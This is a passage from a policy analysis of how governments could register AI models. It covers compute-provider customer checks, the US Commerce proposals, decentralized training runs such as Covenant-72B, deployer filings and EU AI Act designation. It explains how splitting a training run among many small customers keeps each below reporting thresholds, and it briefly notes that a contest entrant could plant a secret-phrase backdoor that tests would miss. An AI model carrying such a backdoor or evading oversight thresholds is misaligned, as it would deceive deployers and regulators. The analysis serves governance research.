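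Model registration would also need a different remedy. The judgment bars Ooki DAO from even applying for registration, which makes sense if the aim is to shut down an illegal trading platform. An authority that wants information about a model should instead ask the court to set a filing deadline, and to order websites to remove the project's pages only if the collective misses it. The authority could let the pages return once it had a complete filing.

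## The US cloud proposal: registration through the sellers of computing power

Most AI developers rent some of the computers they train on from a compute provider, a business such as Amazon or Microsoft that knows who is paying and for how many chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American compute providers to check their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. The government could then have learned about a model without waiting for its developer to register it, but Commerce never finalized the rule.

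The approach suits a company that rents thousands of chips from one seller. It works less well for a training run like Covenant-72B, where each participant is a small customer and no seller sees the whole run.

### Bank-style checks on large customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, a duty called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed something similar for computing power:

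1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, and revises it regularly.
2. The compute provider tracks each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations.
3. It flags customers who are getting close, for instance at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
4. It identifies the customer, its directors and its owners, and asks what the computing power is for. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing these checks loses access.
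5. It reports customers who match a "high-risk" description written by the government.

The scheme would not require compute providers to look at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim expected it to affect very few customers, because training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million and orders of that size usually go through a sales team anyway. They also expected nearly every customer to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. In decentralized training, however, every customer can be far below the threshold while the run as a whole is above it.

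The checks might ask for proof of incorporation, which BigScience, the collective behind BLOOM, did not have. To rent a large cluster, a group like this would have to form a legal entity or find a member willing to sign. Either would give a registration authority someone to contact.

Banking history also suggests that the penalties need to be large. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

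### What the proposed rule required

Commerce based its proposal on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, was about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains Commerce's reasons. The text of the proposed rule is also in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

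Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a compute provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would have had to do the same for anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The proposal set no minimum size, so even free trials would have counted. American customers would have been exempt once the provider had established that they and their owners were American.

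The compute provider would also have had to report within 15 days of learning that a transaction could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The report would contain:

- the customer's name, address and owners;
- how the customer paid, including any crypto wallet;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
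- the type of AI chip;
- how the customer protected the model's weights, and any serious breaches in the previous four years.

This covers much of New York's disclosure statement as well as the EU's compute estimate, except that the developer files neither.

Foreign resellers, which rent computing power from an American company and rent it out again, would have had to run the same identity checks. A reseller would report a large training run to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A supplier that knew a reseller had failed to fix problems with its checks would have 30 days to end the relationship. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

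The proposal's definitions fit collectives fairly well. A customer could be any "group, subgroup, or other organization", which plausibly includes one that never formed a company. Commerce left the technical conditions for a "large AI model" to a later rule, and the duty to report depended on the model rather than on each customer's share of the work. A compute provider that knew a foreign customer was contributing eight chips to a very large joint training run might therefore have had to report it, but providers seldom have a reason to ask how a customer is using so few chips.

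### The rule's status and a later rule on remote access

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training-run reports and the reseller checks. The 2021 order remains in force, and Trump renewed the national emergency it relies on in March 2026, so Commerce could still require American compute providers to identify their foreign customers. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

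Commerce has since regulated cloud computing through export licenses for chips. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to stop customers in restricted countries from using American chips through data centers elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the cutoff as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 330 Nvidia B200 chips. Data centers that already served such companies have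 90 days to get a license, and Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

A license application can show Commerce where chips are going and who will use them, but it is not a report on a training run. The rule also would not have covered Covenant-72B, which had about 135 B200 chips doing useful work at a time, even if all of those chips had been in one building and had served Chinese companies.

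In its proposal, Commerce adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A registration law could similarly add up the computing power of all the machines in a joint training run, whoever owns them.

| | Egan and Heim's proposal | 2024 proposed rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | anyone above the threshold | foreign customers | companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country |
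| What triggers the duty | a customer's total operations | opening an account, or training a large model | the computing power a data center provides to these companies |
| What the government gets | reports on high-risk customers | the customer's identity and details of the run | license applications |
| Status | academic proposal | not finalized | in force |

### Twenty customers and one training run

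Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training software accepted updates from at most 20 peers per round. Split equally among 20 peers, that is 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP each. If compute providers had to report every customer who used more than 10^23 FLOP, each peer would be at about a quarter of the threshold and no provider would file a report, even though the whole run used nearly five times the threshold. Most of the real shares were smaller, because at least 70 accounts contributed at some point.

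If n customers share a training run equally and each has a reporting threshold of T, the run can reach n × T before any of them crosses it. In its comments on the proposed rule, BSA, a software industry group, suggested starting reporting only at a very large amount of compute per foreign customer, for example 10^26 FLOP. With 20 equal participants, a run could then reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP without a report, which is 20 times the compute in New York's definition of a frontier model. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, because an open network divides its work this way.

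Lowering the threshold far enough to catch each peer would bring in many other customers. Based on the European Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chips, 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP takes about 13,500 chip-hours, or $27,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A university laboratory or a small start-up could easily spend that much, whereas Egan and Heim had in mind orders worth tens of millions of dollars.

### Adding up reports from several sellers

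Alternatively, Egan and Heim suggest letting compute providers share information, partly to notice when one customer buys from several of them. They point out that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. Private set intersection could help protect privacy. It lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

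Matching customers would not be enough for an open training run, though, because the participants are different people. The compute providers would need to match projects, for example like this:

1. The authority gives a large joint training run a number, either when the coordinator registers it or when the run becomes publicly known.
2. Compute providers ask customers who rent several data-center chips for weeks at a time whether they are contributing to a joint run, and to which one.
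3. They send the authority the project's number and the customer's chip-hours.
4. The authority adds up the hours for each project.

Because the authority adds up the reports, competing providers don't have to show each other their customer lists. Customers' names could stay with the providers unless the authority had a specific reason to ask for them. The scheme needs a common format, enough participating providers, a law that permits the reports, and honest answers. People who join a lawful public project have little reason to lie about it.

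The authority could check the compute providers' combined reports for a run like Covenant-72B against the public blockchain. If the reports covered 15 of the roughly 24 peers active in an average round, about nine would be missing, because they either owned their machines or rented from somebody outside the scheme.

The total would still be only a rough guide to training compute. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computing power as the training itself takes, because development involves repeated attempts. That difference is well outside the EU's 30% margin, so the coordinator's own estimate would remain the better figure for a filing.

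Billing records would be more useful for a model like Teutonic-I, whose total compute nobody knows. Even if a competitor kept no logs, the company that rented out the chips probably has an invoice. The authority could work out how much chip time the identifiable competitors had rented, though not which hours went into which entry.

### Who bills the peers

Compute providers can see more of an open network than one would expect from the arithmetic. Each of Covenant-72B's peers needed at least eight B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting one is usually much cheaper for someone who wants to take part for a month, while a company that already owns idle servers has reason to use those instead. There appears to be no public count of how many peers rented their machines, so it is not known what share of the run compute providers could have reported.

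Lidin and colleagues required even peers that owned their chips to store their updates at Cloudflare. The 2024 proposal covered companies that rent out storage as well as processing, and Commerce read its definition broadly enough to include services that speed up websites. Cloudflare, an American company, would therefore probably have had to verify the identity of every foreign peer. It could have matched most of the account names on the blockchain to real customers without help from its competitors, but it had no record of those customers' chip-hours.

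This would identify the peers, who know little about the model as a whole. But the coordinator is often a customer too. Covenant AI kept the training text in online storage for the peers to download, and it fine-tuned the finished model off the network. The companies that supplied the storage and any rented chips could probably have told an authority whom they billed. That name would be the most useful to get, because Covenant AI could answer most of the questions on a registration form.

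### Privacy and cost

Privacy is a serious objection to the 2024 proposal because its identity checks applied to rentals of any size. A foreigner renting a small server for a website would have had to give the same personal details as a company training a large model. After public comments, Commerce dropped the idea of requiring national identity numbers, and it told compute providers to restrict access to the records. These changes would not reassure a dissident who rents a server and fears that the records might leak.

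Egan and Heim's threshold would protect nearly all of these customers, but it would miss Covenant-72B's peers. Asking about joint projects seems a reasonable compromise, because it would affect people who rent several data-center chips for weeks but not those who rent a web server.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supported Commerce's goal but argued that its proposals would be ineffective. Companies also worried about cost. Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

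Commerce replied that many compute providers already collected most of the information and could design checks to suit their business. Providers with a good program against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from reporting training runs. The comparison with banks probably overstates the cost of a scheme limited to large models, because banks check hundreds of millions of ordinary accounts. The comparison is fairer for the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, which had no minimum size.

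### Sellers abroad

Customers who dislike the checks could rent from a foreign company instead. Several commenters raised this problem with Commerce, and the 2024 proposal did not cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Egan and Heim agree that if the United States acts alone, it could push customers toward countries with weaker rules and harm the American cloud industry. When they wrote, the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers large enough for a big training run, and American technology companies owned most of them. This put the United States in a strong position to negotiate a common standard. Egan and Heim propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force.

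The November 2026 rule shows that the United States can also reach foreign data centers through the chips they use. It applies to American chips worldwide and covers some changes in how a data center uses them after export. Commerce could similarly make reporting a condition of sale, so that a data center operator in Malaysia would have to agree to report large training runs before buying the chips.

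This would reach farther than a rule for American compute providers, but other governments might resent American reporting rules on their territory. It also wouldn't cover data centers that use Chinese chips. For a developer like DeepSeek, which can train in China, information from China's own authorities would be more useful than anything an American compute provider knows.

### Home computers

A volunteer who trains a model on their own gaming computer isn't renting it, so no compute provider could report the work. The protein-simulation project folding@home used about 280,000 volunteers' graphics chips at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). If each chip could perform 20 trillion useful training operations per second, together they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. Kryś and colleagues warn against reading too much into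 such comparisons, because training a model is very different from simulating proteins.

Memory is still the main obstacle to training large models on home computers. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) split a model into blocks that different machines can train separately. In their best test, each block needed only a few gigabytes of memory, and the assembled model predicted text almost as well as one trained normally (a loss of 1.36 against about 1.32, where lower is better). But the model was small, and the test ran on a single data-center chip. A test over the public internet did worse, with a loss of 1.81. Home computers are a reasonable concern for the future, but they are far from training a model large enough to require registration.

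If a volunteer project does reach that scale, it will probably be easy to find, because it has to recruit thousands of people. The authority would then do better to contact whoever wrote the software and published the weights, as with CrowdGPT, than to look for the volunteers.

Chips that count their own operations could in theory cover machines that people own rather than rent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated billing records as usable now and customer identification as achievable in the near term. Chips with built-in meters would take another 18 months to four years to develop, then about four years to become common enough to matter. Even then, the meters would not identify a chip's owner unless somebody also kept a register of chips.

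### What decentralized training changes

Janet Egan, who had proposed the customer checks with Heim, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Jakub Kryś and Yashvardhan Sharma. They argue that decentralized training makes large runs harder to notice and stop, because there may be no single place to intervene. It also weakens thresholds that apply to each compute provider or customer separately. They think work on customer checks is moving too slowly to keep up.

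However, spreading the chips out does not reduce the number needed. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they have the most chips and can adopt any useful method that a decentralized project invents. Controls on chip exports therefore still matter. Results since then support their prediction. Some start-ups hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but months after that date Covenant-72B was only about level with a model from 2023.

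They also say that no training network was yet fully decentralized. Covenant-72B was not either, because it depended on decisions by Covenant AI. If a network had no coordinator, compute providers' reports would be most valuable, because the authority would have few other sources. But the reports would also be least complete, because nobody would register the project or tell participants its number.

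### Is computing too general to govern?

Skeptics make the more basic objection that the chips used to train language models are also used to forecast the weather and simulate new drugs, and that a count of operations doesn't show whether the result is dangerous. Egan and Heim partly agree. They note that some specialized models already raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons without needing much computing power, and that their scheme would miss these models.

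Compute providers can tell AI training from other work to some extent. Ansari cites software that recognized training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers tested it on cooperative customers, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads a run over several providers. Providers can't distinguish a training run from a large climate simulation by electricity use alone.

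The objection that computing power has many uses is stronger against using it to measure danger than against using its providers to find developers. Money has at least as many uses, yet banks identify the people who move large amounts of it. If a registration authority learns that a customer has rented 10,000 chips for three months, it can ask what they are for, and a customer who is forecasting the weather would need only a few minutes to answer.

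Better algorithms are a harder problem. If they keep reducing the compute that strong models need, governments will have to keep lowering their thresholds. Eventually, a threshold low enough to include every capable model would also include ordinary research at many universities, and compute providers would mostly be checking people who don't need to register.

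## Proposals that put the duty on whoever deploys the model

A company that builds an AI model into a product is usually easier to find than the people who trained the model. It has a legal name and customers, and it knows which model it runs, as two US House committees found when they questioned Airbnb and DoorDash. Some laws and proposals therefore put duties on companies that deploy models. Others let an authority act, or ask a supporting organization to help, when no developer comes forward.

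Teutonic-I, the winner of a contest on the Bittensor network, is a hard test for these rules because nobody has full records of the data or computing power used to train it. Suppose a software company in Lyon wants to sell online shops a customer service assistant built on the model. The license allows this, but dendriteholdings released only a base model, which doesn't reliably follow instructions, and didn't include the tokenizer. The company would have to find the tokenizer and then fine-tune the model on example conversations.

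Fine-tuning on 200 million tokens would take about 1 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about one three-thousandth of the cutoff the European Commission uses when a modified model's original compute is unknown, so fine-tuning would not make the Lyon company the provider.

### A ban on using unregistered models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed making it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Only developers would register. They would tell the government in confidence about the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model itself. The threshold for registration would be near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

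Customers would help enforce registration. A business would ask its supplier for proof of registration before signing a contract, and a developer without proof would lose sales. This would let the authority put pressure on a developer abroad without collecting a fine there.

If the ban covered Teutonic-I, which is much weaker than the models this threshold was meant for, the Lyon company couldn't register the model itself and would have to persuade the contest's organizers to do so. They could describe the architecture and the contest's rules, but not the training data. Hadfield and colleagues want substantial penalties for inadequate disclosures, with deregistration as the minimum, and they make no allowance for a developer who honestly doesn't know. If the authority canceled the registration, the company would have to withdraw its assistant, so deregistration would hurt the companies that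 rely on a free model more than the developer who gives it away.

The ban might improve record-keeping in the next contest, though. Alibaba loses no revenue if Airbnb stops using its free weights, but people who hold a network's tokens presumably hope that business use will raise the tokens' price. If European companies could use only registered models, the contest's organizers would therefore have a reason to demand training records from contestants.

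The law could let a deployer register an already public model if its developer hasn't. The registration form would then have to ask for information a deployer can find out.

### When the integrator becomes the provider

The EU already moves the duty to the deployer in one situation. When a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that built the product (the integrator) is the provider.

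This rule doesn't affect the Lyon company, because Dendriteholdings used the Apache 2.0 license, which excludes no territory. Uploading a model to a public repository is one of the Commission's examples of placing it on the market, so if the upload was a commercial activity, the organizers or whoever controls the account would be the provider. If it wasn't, the model may have no provider, because the Lyon company didn't develop it. The company would still be the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product, and would have to tell shoppers that they were talking to an AI, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

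If dendriteholdings added a sentence to the license excluding the EU, the company could become the provider of the model too. It would not need an authorized representative, since it is already in the EU, but its duties could be heavier than dendriteholdings'. A license that bars Europeans from using a model is probably not "free and open-source" under the AI Act, so the usual exemption from technical documentation would not apply. Assuming the model counts as general-purpose, the company would have to describe a training process it knows almost nothing about.

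It would also violate the license unless it had negotiated separate permission. The Commission's approach therefore works best when the integrator has a contract with the developer, because the integrator can ask for the training records as part of that contract.

A legislature could extend the rule to every model whose provider hasn't come forward. The AI Act similarly requires importers of high-risk AI systems to check that the foreign provider has prepared the required documents, but it has no importer role for general-purpose models. An extended rule would have to limit integrators' duties to what they can find out, as the Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification.

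### Listing a model that nobody notified

If the European Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it of, it can designate it as such. The July 2026 version of the law, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 52* page, also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

The European Commission distinguishes between two kinds of designation. The first applies when a model met the legal test for high-impact capabilities and its provider failed to notify the Commission. The provider's duties then run from the moment the model met the test, and the Commission can fine the provider. The second applies when a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the test. In that case, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so they arguably never start if nobody knows who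 the provider is.

An annex to the Act lists the criteria for the second kind, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could test much of this on an open-weight model without the developer's help. The number of business users is harder to check. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but businesses can often download weights without registering. Reports from companies like the one in Lyon would help show how widely a model had spread.

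Teutonic-I would almost certainly not qualify. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A collective's model that stays a year or two behind the leading companies' models could therefore never qualify, unless its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

If a successor did qualify and no provider answered, the AI Office would have to rely on the powers listed on the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can request information or access to the model, require measures to reduce risks, impose fines, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Nearly all of these powers depend on having a provider to address. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*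 reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. It could send one to Teutonic-I's four named authors, but not to somebody who had uploaded a model anonymously.

Mätzler also says that the Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on other people's models. The Lyon company could use it to report an unlisted model. Filing a formal complaint would be harder, because Article 89 of the Act requires a complaint to include a point of contact for the model's provider.

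A listing would still have some value. The Commission could download the weights, publish its own evaluation and warn businesses about any dangers it found. Public agencies and insurers might then refuse to deal with products built on the model. But the listing alone would not require the Lyon company to stop using it. If the law barred businesses from deploying a listed model until somebody had filed for it, companies that depended on it would have a strong reason to file.

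### Stewards for open-source projects

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers the security of software and connected devices, sets lighter duties for organizations that support open-source software without being its manufacturer. It calls them "open-source software stewards" and defines a steward as a legal person that provides sustained, systematic support for developing particular open-source products intended for commercial use, and keeps those products viable. Lawmakers had in mind organizations like the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of software projects.

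A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027, and it is debatable whether model weights alone count as software under it, so the act is mainly relevant here as a template.

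The steward of a training network might publish a contact address, keep a list of official versions, store whatever training records exist and warn users about dangerous flaws. It wouldn't have to vouch for training data it had never seen. These limited duties would reduce the incentive to avoid having a steward, because the steward could be reachable without being liable for the whole model.

It is less clear who would be the steward for Teutonic-I. Steeves and the other three authors ran the contest, but an individual can't be a steward under the EU definition, and dendriteholdings may or may not be a legal person. An organization that maintained the Bittensor blockchain would support 128 subnets, which is arguably too general to count as supporting a particular model. The peers and validators don't keep the model viable by themselves. The organizers would probably have to create a foundation.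 Consilience already has a candidate, the Psyche Foundation, which published the model's weights.

Developers might call themselves stewards to avoid the heavier duties. Covenant AI chose the design and training data of Covenant-72B and published the weights, so it should not qualify as a steward. An AI law could exclude anyone who makes those decisions, much as the Cyber Resilience Act excludes manufacturers.

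The act keeps the main burden on the company that sells the finished product. That company must choose components carefully, including free ones, and keep a list of the software in the product. If the Lyon company sold its assistant as software for shops to install, it would already have to do this for the ordinary code, so adding the model to the list would be little extra work.

### What the company could truthfully file

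The Lyon company could fill in about half of a typical registration form:

| Field | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint | one for the downloaded weights and one for its fine-tuned version |
| Size and architecture | 8,602,037,248 parameters in 32 layers |
| Its own fine-tuning | about 10^19 FLOP, with a description of the conversations used |
| Test results | its own, with methods and settings |
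| Use | customer service for online shops, with the number of users and the safeguards |
| Contact | its own address |
| Original developer | four authors' names and an account name |
| Starting model of the contest | unknown |
| Original training data | unknown |
| Original training compute | unknown |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and fine-tuning changes it, as quantizing changed miqu's. Filing both fingerprints would link the company's version to the one it downloaded. If other companies did the same, the authority could trace many products back to a shared model.

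The company could also correct or add to the published description. Dendriteholdings markets the model as having 10 billion parameters, but the weights contain 8.6 billion. The model's settings set a maximum length of 2,097,152 tokens, but the contest tested passages of only 2,048, so the company could find out how well the model handles its customers' long conversations.

A deployer's safety tests would be useful but limited. If an assistant gave harmful answers in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 300 test conversations would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A deployer that sees none can therefore conclude that the true rate is probably below 1%. But at 50,000 conversations a month, a rate just below 1% would mean nearly 500 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

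### A model's history or the finished model

A legislature that wants deployers to file has to decide whether they must report how the model was made or what it does. Reporting how it was made requires a developer who kept records. Anyone with the weights can report much of what the model does, and the authority can check those results by repeating the tests, which it usually can't do for statements about training data.

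However, the missing history is a loss. Copyright holders want to know whether their work was in the training data, and testing the model doesn't reliably show this. A competitor in the Teutonic contest could also have given the model a backdoor by training it to misbehave when it encounters a secret phrase. The contest measured how well models predicted ordinary text, so its test might have missed the backdoor, and the Lyon company would be unlikely to try the right phrase.

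Training compute is easier to drop as a criterion when the duty falls on deployers. Lawmakers chose it largely because it is easy to estimate before a model exists, but a deployer has the finished model and can measure its capabilities directly.

A requirement to provide a model's history doesn't guarantee that anyone will comply. Open Future, a European think tank, complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that three major companies released new models in the EU without meaningful summaries of their training data. All three had signed the EU's code of practice for these models.

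The European Commission already lets providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 omit unavailable information about the training data, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. A deployer's registration form could similarly require facts about the finished model but accept "unknown" for its history. The authority could then test models with large gaps more thoroughly. It should not accept "unknown" from a coordinator planning a new training run, since that would reward people for keeping no records.

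### The burden on companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that rules for users can be more burdensome than rules for developers because user rules affect many more businesses. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required many companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI influenced decisions such as hiring. An employer might have needed both to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users would also have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers might struggle with.

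The last point is a good argument against asking the Lyon company about Teutonic-I's history, but a weaker one against requiring a short filing about the company's own tests and use. The company could avoid even that filing by paying for a commercial model whose developer had already registered it. Small businesses might therefore abandon open models, which would help the largest developers. An exemption for products with few users would reduce the problem and be better than one based on the number of employees, because a tiny company can have millions of users.

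Duplicate filings are easier to deal with. Suppose 500 companies use the same model and a full filing takes 40 hours. Separate filings would take 20,000 hours in total, mostly spent repeating the same work. If the first company's filing gave the model a number, and each of the others needed one hour to cite it and describe its own use, the total would be 539 hours. Each company would prefer that another went first. Under the EU's chemicals rules, which address the same problem, companies that make or import the same substance generally register it jointly and share the cost of the data.

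### Private users and late filings

A person who runs Teutonic-I at home would be unlikely to file anything under these proposals. Hadfield and colleagues would apply their ban to individuals as well as companies, but an authority would struggle to enforce it against individuals without inspecting private computers. The attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks would have ignored the ban. Supporters can reply that a business may expose thousands of customers to a faulty model, while a private user mostly exposes themselves. That is a good reason to start with businesses, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse.

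A deployer's filing also comes late. Under Article 52 the Commission can learn about a large model before training ends, but the Lyon company would file only after the weights were public and other people had copies. Duties on hosting sites such as Hugging Face could take effect earlier, though they would not cover files shared in other ways.

Late information can still help. There are far too many models online for an authority to test them all, but reports from businesses would show which ones people depend on. If someone found a serious flaw in a model, the authority could warn every company that had filed that model's fingerprint. But if a model is dangerous as soon as anyone can download it, a filing by deployers can't replace one by the developer.

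### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to the developer's activities as a whole and could include a duty to report regularly on dangerous capabilities it had discovered.

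They argue that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the 10^26 threshold in a California bill of that year. Rules for models also require a legal definition of when a modified model becomes a new one. Under their approach, nobody would have to decide whether the Teutonic contest produced one model or 203.

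But their approach wouldn't cover the contest. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, training Covenant-72B would have cost about $550,000. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $114 million, about a ninth of the spending threshold. Donated computing time might not count toward that threshold, as with the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a large company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that this would probably be obvious, and that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Those methods wouldn't help with a collective, whose members really are independent.

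Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would leave out smaller developers, and admit having no very good answer if highly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. Strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using the most advanced models for defense.

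Their priorities make sense as long as the most dangerous capabilities belong to a few rich companies, which have the most to report and are easiest to hold responsible. But an authority would learn little about models from anyone else, even if thousands of businesses used them. Larger deployers could provide some of that information in a short filing, without every user having to write an impact assessment.
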